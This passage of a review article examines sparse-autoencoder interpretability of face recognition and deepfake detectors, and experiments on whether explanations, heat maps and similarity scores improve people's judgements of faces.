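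That is a small rise in absolute terms, but it more than tripled the errors of two of the networks. The threshold was also very lenient. If the direction is at right angles to both embeddings, an edit of strength 1 cuts a score of 0.60 to 0.42, and a stricter threshold could reject that lower score. Todorov and colleagues don't report whether the edits caused more false matches, which might happen if different people's embeddings were given a shared feature such as glasses.

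Face embeddings make this fairly easy to study because only the cosine calculation comes after them. Suppose two strangers' unit-length embeddings score 0.45 at a threshold of 0.40, and both have a value of 0.5 along the "glasses" direction. That direction contributes 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, to the score. Removing it from both embeddings leaves 0.20 and reduces each one's squared length to 0.75. The new cosine is 0.20 / 0.75, or 0.27, so the system would no longer accept the match. SCOUT has all the parts needed for this test, but the study doesn't use it to explain any individual match.

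A complete list of the features behind a match would be harder to get, because 32 features leave out much of the embedding. Todorov and colleagues report reconstruction errors of 0.0006 to 0.0008, which appear to be averages over the embedding's 512 numbers. That would make the total error as high as 0.41 (0.0008 × 512), compared with the embedding's squared length of 1. The reported cosines between embeddings and reconstructions, 0.77 to 0.83, also imply that about 30% to 40% is missing. FaceMINT reached a cosine of 0.9998 for one of the same networks, but it used 400 active features, which are hardly easier to read than 512 numbers.

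The missing part doesn't spoil SCOUT's edits, because the system adds a direction to the original embedding and leaves the rest unchanged. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, also preserve the missing part when they edit general vision models. They change a feature, reconstruct the activation and add back what the autoencoder failed to reproduce. They then run the rest of the system and compare its outputs. In one test, when they suppressed "sand" in a model that labels the parts of a scene, the other parts kept their labels.

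### The Deepfake Detective

In *The Deepfake Detective*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) examined the internal workings of a deepfake detector. They took the image encoder of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small multimodal language model, and added a layer that classifies faces as real or fake. They used 250 genuine and 250 fake faces and report near-perfect accuracy on the training images, but they don't report accuracy on new images. They also write that they fine-tuned the encoder "lightly, if at all", so its features may come mostly from Qwen's general training and have little to do with detecting fakes.

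They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of five layers, from early to late. Unlike SCOUT's, each autoencoder has fewer features than its layer has numbers, with one feature for every eight numbers, up to 16,384 features. It therefore compresses the layer and can't give a separate direction to each of a larger number of overlapping features. The activations of 500 images also span at most 500 dimensions, so they can't determine thousands of separate directions.

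The reported sparsity is inconsistent. The share of features active for an average image is given as 5% to 15% in the main text but 20.8% in the appendix. According to the main text, only 10% to 30% of features were ever active. If the appendix figure is right, many of these must have been active for a large share of the images, which would make them poor detectors of any specific flaw.

The second part of the study, which Sahoo and Junkin call forensic manifold analysis, adds flaws to images and follows how the activations change. They took ten faces, five genuine and five fake, and applied four flaws at eight levels of severity: warped geometry, inconsistent lighting, a blurred face boundary and mismatched colour. For each flaw and layer, they measured three things:

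- **Intrinsic dimension** is the number of independent directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations. A value of 1 means that they move along a single line as the flaw gets worse.
- **Curvature** measures how much the path bends. For three successive points, it is the length of (third − 2 × second + first). The points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) give 0, while (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) give 1.41.
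- **Selectivity** is the average size of the correlation between each unit's activation and the severity of the flaw, from 0 to 1.

In the earliest layer, one or two directions were enough for every flaw, and selectivity was only 0.1 to 0.2. In the fourth layer, selectivity reached about 0.5 for warping and blur, and warping needed three or four directions. Colour had little effect until the final layers. Sahoo and Junkin conclude that the middle layers separate the flaws and the last layer combines them into a decision.

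Because the researchers added the blur themselves, the experiment shows that blur changes the activations, but not that the detector uses those activations to recognise fakes. Almost any gradual change to an image will shift some units gradually, so the study needed a comparison with a harmless change, such as moving the whole face slightly to one side. The choice of flaws is also odd for this dataset, because its fakes are faces generated whole by StyleGAN and have no boundary where a new face meets old skin.

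Two other experiments do change the inside of the network. In one, Sahoo and Junkin disturbed individual layers and measured the change in the detector's outputs. The effect was largest for the first block (a score of 50.4) and smallest for the last (13.5). This could mean that the early layers matter most, or that a disturbance grows as it passes through later layers. Sahoo and Junkin don't explain how they made disturbances in different layers comparable.

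In the other, they moved activations along directions chosen from the autoencoder's features. Accuracy rose as they steered in the positive direction, peaked at a strength of about 1.5, and fell when they steered in the negative direction. Steering clearly affected the detector's decisions, but it may have worked like lowering the threshold for calling an image fake. If it adds 1 to every image's "fake" output, the detector catches more fakes and wrongly flags more genuine faces, and overall accuracy rises whenever the first effect is larger. Any direction that raises the "fake" output would do this, whether or not it represents blur.

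| Claim | Evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A SCOUT feature stands for baldness | Correlation with CLIP's scores | A check on photographs of one person with and without hair |
| The feature controls baldness in the embedding | Intervention, judged from decoded faces | A comparison with simpler directions |
| SCOUT's edits barely affect matching | Intervention on the recogniser's scores | Stricter thresholds and false matches |
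| The detector's middle layers encode blur and warping | Intervention on the image, correlation inside the network | A harmless change for comparison |
| One feature is a "warping detector" | Correlation | Removing the feature from a warped fake |
| Selected features drive the "fake" verdict | Intervention on activations | Random directions, and separate results for real and fake faces |

### Would another training run find the same features?

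Both studies treat the features as something the autoencoder discovered in the network, but research on language models gives reason for caution. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They matched the features of each pair and counted two as the same if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. The paired autoencoders shared only 42% of their features on the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% on the much larger Llama 3 8B. With nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these had a clear meaning, so a single run both produces unstable features and misses interpretable ones.

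Explanations can change even when the dictionary stays the same. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two encoders can share a dictionary, reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different features for the same input. In the small example above, "hat" and "beard and glasses" both reproduced (3, 4) exactly. If the vendor retrained the autoencoder and an officer's explanation changed from one to the other, the officer would have good reason to distrust both, although the recogniser and its score hadn't changed.

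Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the features these autoencoders find are real. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. BatchTopK, the type of autoencoder SCOUT uses, was one of three types that accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. For faces, this would favour beards over an unusual scar, even though the scar may be more useful for telling people apart.

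They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders. One version let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its random start, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target originally at right angles to it, which slightly weakens the case against autoencoders. But the result still shows that good scores on these tests don't prove that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

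Neither face study reports a repeat run with different starting values or a test with random directions. SCOUT has better evidence of repeatability, because four autoencoders, trained separately on four different networks, each had a feature for baldness, which is unlikely to be chance. But a second run on the same network might still divide up the rest of the embedding differently. Each autoencoder took about 20 minutes to train on one graphics card, so this would be quick to check.

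Todorov and colleagues cite the low similarity between their features, an average absolute cosine of 0.045 to 0.058, as a sign that the dictionary is diverse. Random directions in 512 dimensions would average about 0.035, so similarity this low doesn't show whether the dictionary is good or meaningless.

SCOUT's "bald" direction would probably outperform a random one, because even the best of 8,192 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.17 with any given target. A tougher comparison would be the average embedding of the 1,024 bald faces minus the average for the other 1,024, which requires no autoencoder. If that direction edits faces equally well, the sparse autoencoder adds little for concepts people can already name, and its value would lie in finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

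Instability matters a great deal if an expert tells a court that the network "uses" a certain feature, but it matters less to someone who only wants to edit embeddings, because they can test whether an edit works.

### What face research borrows and gives back

Most methods in this field came from elsewhere. Grad-CAM, LIME, RISE and SHAP were built for general classifiers or other models, and the randomisation checks for heat maps came from work on ordinary image networks. Face researchers adopted sparse autoencoders mainly from work on language models. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that mechanistic interpretability began with vision models, where researchers found units that respond to curves, before many of them turned to language.

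Face research can also help interpretability research. Interpretability researchers rarely know the right explanation for a network's output, and Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes how this has left them with tests that contradict each other. With faces, they can construct part of the explanation themselves, using the repainted photographs of the inpainting game or fakes paired with their genuine originals. They could try a new attribution method on these images before anyone relies on it for medical scans, where no such originals exist.

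Face recognition also has an unusually simple last step. A short calculation gives the effect of a feature in a face embedding on the match, as with the glasses above. In a language model, a feature in a middle layer passes through many more layers before it affects a word, and its effect can depend on everything else in the text. Face embeddings are therefore a good place to test whether a feature dictionary can account for a model's decisions.

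The advantage is of limited help in studying what the network represents internally. Repainting a nose changes its shape, skin texture and shading at once, so a researcher who knows that the nose affected the decision still doesn't know which of these the network represents. A forgery mask records what the forger changed, which may not be what the detector used. Photographs also have no labels for the features a network should have learned from them.

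Researchers could better test whether a feature dictionary captures what a detector relies on by planting a feature. They could put the same faint mark on every fake in a training set, train a detector, and test it on fakes without the mark. If the detector misses most of them, it had relied on the mark, and a good feature dictionary should contain a direction for it. Removing that direction should stop the detector from flagging marked images. Neither SCOUT nor *The Deepfake Detective* includes such a test.

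A method that passed might still fail on ordinary detectors. Chaszczewicz warns that results from datasets with known answers don't necessarily carry over to real ones. A planted mark is also easy to find because it is either present or absent, always looks the same and is unrelated to the rest of the face. Age, by contrast, affects skin, hair and bone together, and the traces of a new forgery method may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

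## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Studies of how people respond to explanations measure four outcomes: whether people like an explanation, whether they feel more confident after reading it, whether they decide more accurately, and whether they get better at following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. People can like an explanation and feel more confident without improving on either of the last two measures.

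Suppose an officer reviews 100 pairs of faces with a system that judges 80 of them correctly. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the system when it is right (80 pairs) | 64 | 70 |
| Follows the system when it is wrong (20 pairs) | 8 | 14 |
| Agrees with the system | 72 | 84 |
| Decides correctly | 76 | 76 |

She decides correctly when she follows a right verdict or overrules a wrong one. She makes 76 correct decisions both without the explanation (64 + 12) and with it (70 + 6). The explanation makes her agree with the system more often, so she follows six more right verdicts but catches six of its 20 errors instead of 12.

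With a more accurate system, the same persuasion would look like an improvement. If the system were right about 95 pairs and she followed right and wrong verdicts at the same rates as before, the explanation would raise her score from 79 to 84.6. If the system were right about only 60 pairs, the explanation would lower her score from 72 to 64.5. A rise in a person's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that an explanation contained useful information. To find out whether it did, researchers have to look at right and wrong verdicts separately.

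### Explanations people like

Detectors often recognise generated faces by fine patterns that people can hardly see, and their heat maps may then cover almost the whole picture. In *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021) tried to make these maps easier to understand. They trained a second detector on images filtered to smooth fine texture but keep edges. Its maps more often marked visible oddities, such as mismatched earrings or strange teeth.

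In their study, 84 people each looked at 20 fake images. For each image, they saw one map from each of the two detectors and chose the one closer to their own idea of why the image was fake. They chose the second detector's maps 71% of the time.

Wang and colleagues had changed the detector to make its maps look right, so the second map wasn't a better explanation of the same decision. The change also raised errors from 3 to 143 per 10,000 test images. On filtered images, the ordinary detector's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, which shows how much it had relied on the fine patterns. A map covering the whole face was at least consistent with that. A chart of frequencies, like the ones Huber and Damer draw for face recognition, would probably have explained the ordinary detector better than any map of locations.

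Changing the model may still be reasonable for a journalist who needs clues she can check by eye. A newsroom could also use the more accurate detector for verdicts and the other to suggest clues, as long as it didn't present those clues as the reasons for the verdicts.

After the test, 73.2% of the participants felt they had become better at recognising fakes. Wang and colleagues didn't check whether they had improved, and every image in the test was a fake.

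*LayLens* (Narang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite an existing detector's technical explanation in simple words. Fifteen people each looked at ten manipulated images. They preferred the simplified explanation in 65.3% of cases and said it took less mental effort in 81.3%. They rated the simplified explanations significantly clearer and easier to understand, but not significantly more accurate (p = 0.30). The accuracy ratings measure how accurate the explanations seemed, not how often the participants were right. Twelve of the 15 felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future, but the study included no genuine images, so it could not test whether they could tell real images from fake ones.

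LayLens also uses an image editor to recreate what the original photograph may have looked like, and participants found this comparison helpful in 69.3% of cases. The comparison could be quite misleading if the detector wrongly flags a genuine photograph, because the tool would show an invented "original" next to the real photograph and a user might take the differences as proof of tampering.

Other studies also collected ratings instead of decisions, including Baldassarre and colleagues' survey of 34 people and the evaluation of XPlainVerse's explanations. *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026) had three computer vision experts judge explanations only for images that the detector had classified correctly. This leaves out convincing explanations for wrong verdicts, which are the most likely to do harm.

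### Confidence is a poor guide to skill

In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) show why feeling better at detecting fakes is weak evidence of being better at it. They had 110 people judge 40 videos from each of two datasets, FakeAVCeleb and DFDC. Half of the videos were fake. After each answer, participants learned whether the video was real. They then judged the same videos again in a new order.

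| | FakeAVCeleb | DFDC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first time | 63.3% | 59.5% |
| Accuracy, second time | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| Average accuracy over both rounds | 65.6% | 63.8% |
| Average confidence afterwards | 77.6% | 76.7% |

The participants overestimated themselves by about 12 points on the first dataset and 13 on the second. On DFDC, confidence did not correlate significantly with accuracy, so asking people how sure they were would not have identified the better judges.

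Even the improvement may come from people remembering some of the answers rather than becoming more skilled. The second time, they also misjudged about a fifth of the videos they had first judged correctly, despite having learned the correct answers in between. Any study of whether explanations teach people to spot fakes should therefore test participants on new videos.

Hashmi and colleagues suggest that software could point out facial artefacts or mismatches between sound and picture. They didn't test AI assistance, and they note that only controlled experiments can show whether it would help.

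People in these experiments also know they are looking for fakes. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), participants who had not been told to look for deepfakes classified only 51% of videos correctly. An explanation that helps a moderator check a suspect video may not help someone who scrolls past the video with no reason to suspect it.

### A heat map beside the verdict

*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of heat maps. The researchers recruited 1,260 people online, without requiring any expertise. Each person judged 18 faces without help and then 18 new ones with help from a detector. Participants saw either the detector's verdict, a heat map, or both. For each of these three kinds of help, half the participants used an ordinary detector and half used one trained to focus on areas that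 people consider important, which made six groups of 210 people.

Without help, people were right about 56% of the time. The table shows the results with help.

| Help from the detector | Ordinary detector | Human-guided detector |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 59% | 61% |
| Heat map only | about 56% | about 56% |
| Verdict and heat map | about 56% | about 56% |

The heat map didn't help, and adding it to the verdict seems to have cancelled the verdict's small benefit. Accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of about 16 points, so a 3-point gap between two groups of 210 is only about twice its standard error. The 5-point gap for the human-guided detector is more convincing.

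People generally agreed with the detector more often when they saw the map and the verdict than when they saw only the verdict. This pattern is close to the one in the invented table, but worse for accuracy. Boyd and colleagues suggest that the map made people trust the verdict more, which hurt their accuracy because the detectors were poor. The ordinary detector was right about half the time and the human-guided one about 60% of the time.

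The human-guided detector's maps were also much closer than the ordinary detector's to the areas that people marked when explaining their own decisions. This made the maps more plausible, but they didn't make people more accurate.

However, this was a hard test for heat maps. The faces were generated whole, so there was no altered region to find. The map was a ten-second animation that showed the maps of ten trained models in turn, and nobody had shown that these maps were faithful. Two-thirds of the faces were fake, so someone who always answered "fake" would have scored 67%, more than the average of any group. A good map of a strong detector, used on face swaps, might help people more.

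In a follow-up, Boyd and colleagues replaced the detector with made-up verdicts that were right 90% of the time. The 50 people who saw them were right 63.2% of the time and agreed with the verdicts 62.8% of the time. These averages imply that people followed about 64% of the right verdicts and 48% of the wrong ones. Another group of 50 were also told that the verdicts were 90% accurate. They were right 65.2% of the time, and the same calculation implies that they followed about 67% of the right verdicts and 51% of the wrong ones. The two-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance in groups this small, but telling people the true accuracy of the verdicts may have made them follow wrong ones slightly more often.

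Marks on a video may be more helpful when they come from other people. In *Collab*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that lets viewers draw boxes around suspicious parts of a video and give reasons, then merges their marks and shows them to others. In a seven-day study of 90 people, accuracy was 88.1% with the full tool and 79.7% without the merging step. This result supports pooling viewers' judgements but isn't evidence that explaining a detector's decision helps.

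### Verdicts and scores without reasons

Several larger or better-controlled experiments tested only a system's output. *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2022) reports two online studies in which 15,016 participants judged videos, then saw a detector's prediction and could change their answers. According to *Diverse Misinformation*, people alone were right 66% of the time, the model 65%, and people who had seen its prediction 73%.

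People and the model together did better than either alone because they made different kinds of mistakes. But the model's wrong predictions often made people less accurate. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg, 2022) points out that all 304 paid participants in one part of the study saw the predictions, so there was no control group. Some of them might have improved just by taking a second look.

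In face matching, the system is often much better than the person, and people tend to make its results worse. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five earlier experiments in which verdicts from a simulated face recognition system improved people's accuracy. However, people using it still did worse than the system alone, because they overturned some of its correct decisions and failed to correct its errors.

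*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports the recent experiment that comes closest to testing explanations. Seventy-five people judged 160 pairs of faces. They saw the system's verdict on every pair, and for half of the pairs they also saw a similarity score as a percentage. Kokje and colleagues call the score "explanatory information", but it doesn't explain why the faces received that score.

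Adding the score raised accuracy by only 1.13%. The odds of a correct answer rose by 36% when the verdict was right and fell by about 27% when it was wrong, although the fall wasn't statistically significant, since each condition had only six wrong verdicts. People were also more likely to call their answers "definite" when they saw the score. The score may have worked mainly by persuading people to accept the verdict, and the system was right often enough for this to raise accuracy overall.

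The percentage was also easy to misread. The system required a similarity of at least 60% for a match, so it would label a pair scoring 55% a mismatch. Someone who read that score as a probability would think the faces probably matched. Police may have made the same mistake with Richardson's "85 percent match".

A label of "same" or "different" affects how people compare faces, even without an explanation. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Seeing a previous decision influenced their ratings, whether they believed it came from a computer or a person. Telling people to disregard the label may not remove its influence. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites an experiment in which people followed labels that the researchers had told them to ignore.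 As its title indicates, people also rely on the system more when they are in a hurry, as many moderators are.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) came closer to a police search. The researchers showed 149 people a photograph of a perpetrator and three candidates, all presumably innocent, with randomly assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the similarity of the highest-scoring candidate at 4.21 on average and that of the lowest-scoring candidate at 3.20. But the scores didn't affect whom they picked as the perpetrator. Of the 110 people who picked someone, about a third chose each candidate.

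Background information had a stronger effect. In a second search, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time, and one as having served in the military. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man with the similar crimes, 26.2% the prisoner and 22.6% the veteran. The race of the faces could also explain the difference between the two searches, because the first used only white men and the second only Black men. Most participants also failed an attention check.

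The screen in the first search listed the facial features that the software had supposedly compared. Every participant saw this simple explanation, so the experiment tested the effect of the scores but not of the explanation.

### What is known about trained examiners

None of these experiments tested whether a heat map or a written explanation helps trained facial examiners make better decisions, so there is effectively no evidence on explanations for this group.

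Some evidence covers how professionals use a system's output other than explanations. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* describes a study of passport staff who checked applicants' photographs against eight candidates chosen by an algorithm. The algorithm could reliably find a matching person among more than a million, but the staff's errors limited how much this helped. Stewart and Kukucka report that professional facial examiners have averaged error rates of around 30% in simulated searches, with large differences between individuals.

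Examiners may be more careful than the online volunteers, since some studies have found that they decide more conservatively than novices. It is less clear that training protects them from being swayed. In a fingerprint study that Stewart and Kukucka describe, researchers shuffled the software's list of candidates before giving it to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often identified it as a match, whether or not it was one. Many people who run face searches have no such training. According to a US government report cited by Stewart and Kukucka, only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training.

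Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding scores until the examiner has recorded a decision, then documenting any change she makes after seeing them. The same procedure would suit explanations, because it would preserve her independent opinion and show when an explanation had changed her decision.

An experiment could test whether explanations help examiners catch wrong verdicts. One group would see only the verdict, a second the verdict with its explanation, and a third the verdict with a heat map from an unrelated pair of images. If the second group caught more wrong verdicts than the third, the explanation would have given them information and not just reassurance. Narang and colleagues, who ran the XPlainVerse competition, leave to future work whether explanations help users verify and act on a verdict.

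Such an experiment would need far more wrong verdicts than Kokje and colleagues used. Each group would have to make about 95 decisions on wrong verdicts for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of errors caught, and more if each examiner made several of those decisions. If the system were wrong 5% of the time, each group would have to make about 1,900 decisions in total, or 48 pairs for each of 40 examiners. Researchers could reduce this total by including extra wrong verdicts, but the examiners might then notice that the system was unreliable and trust it less than they would at work.
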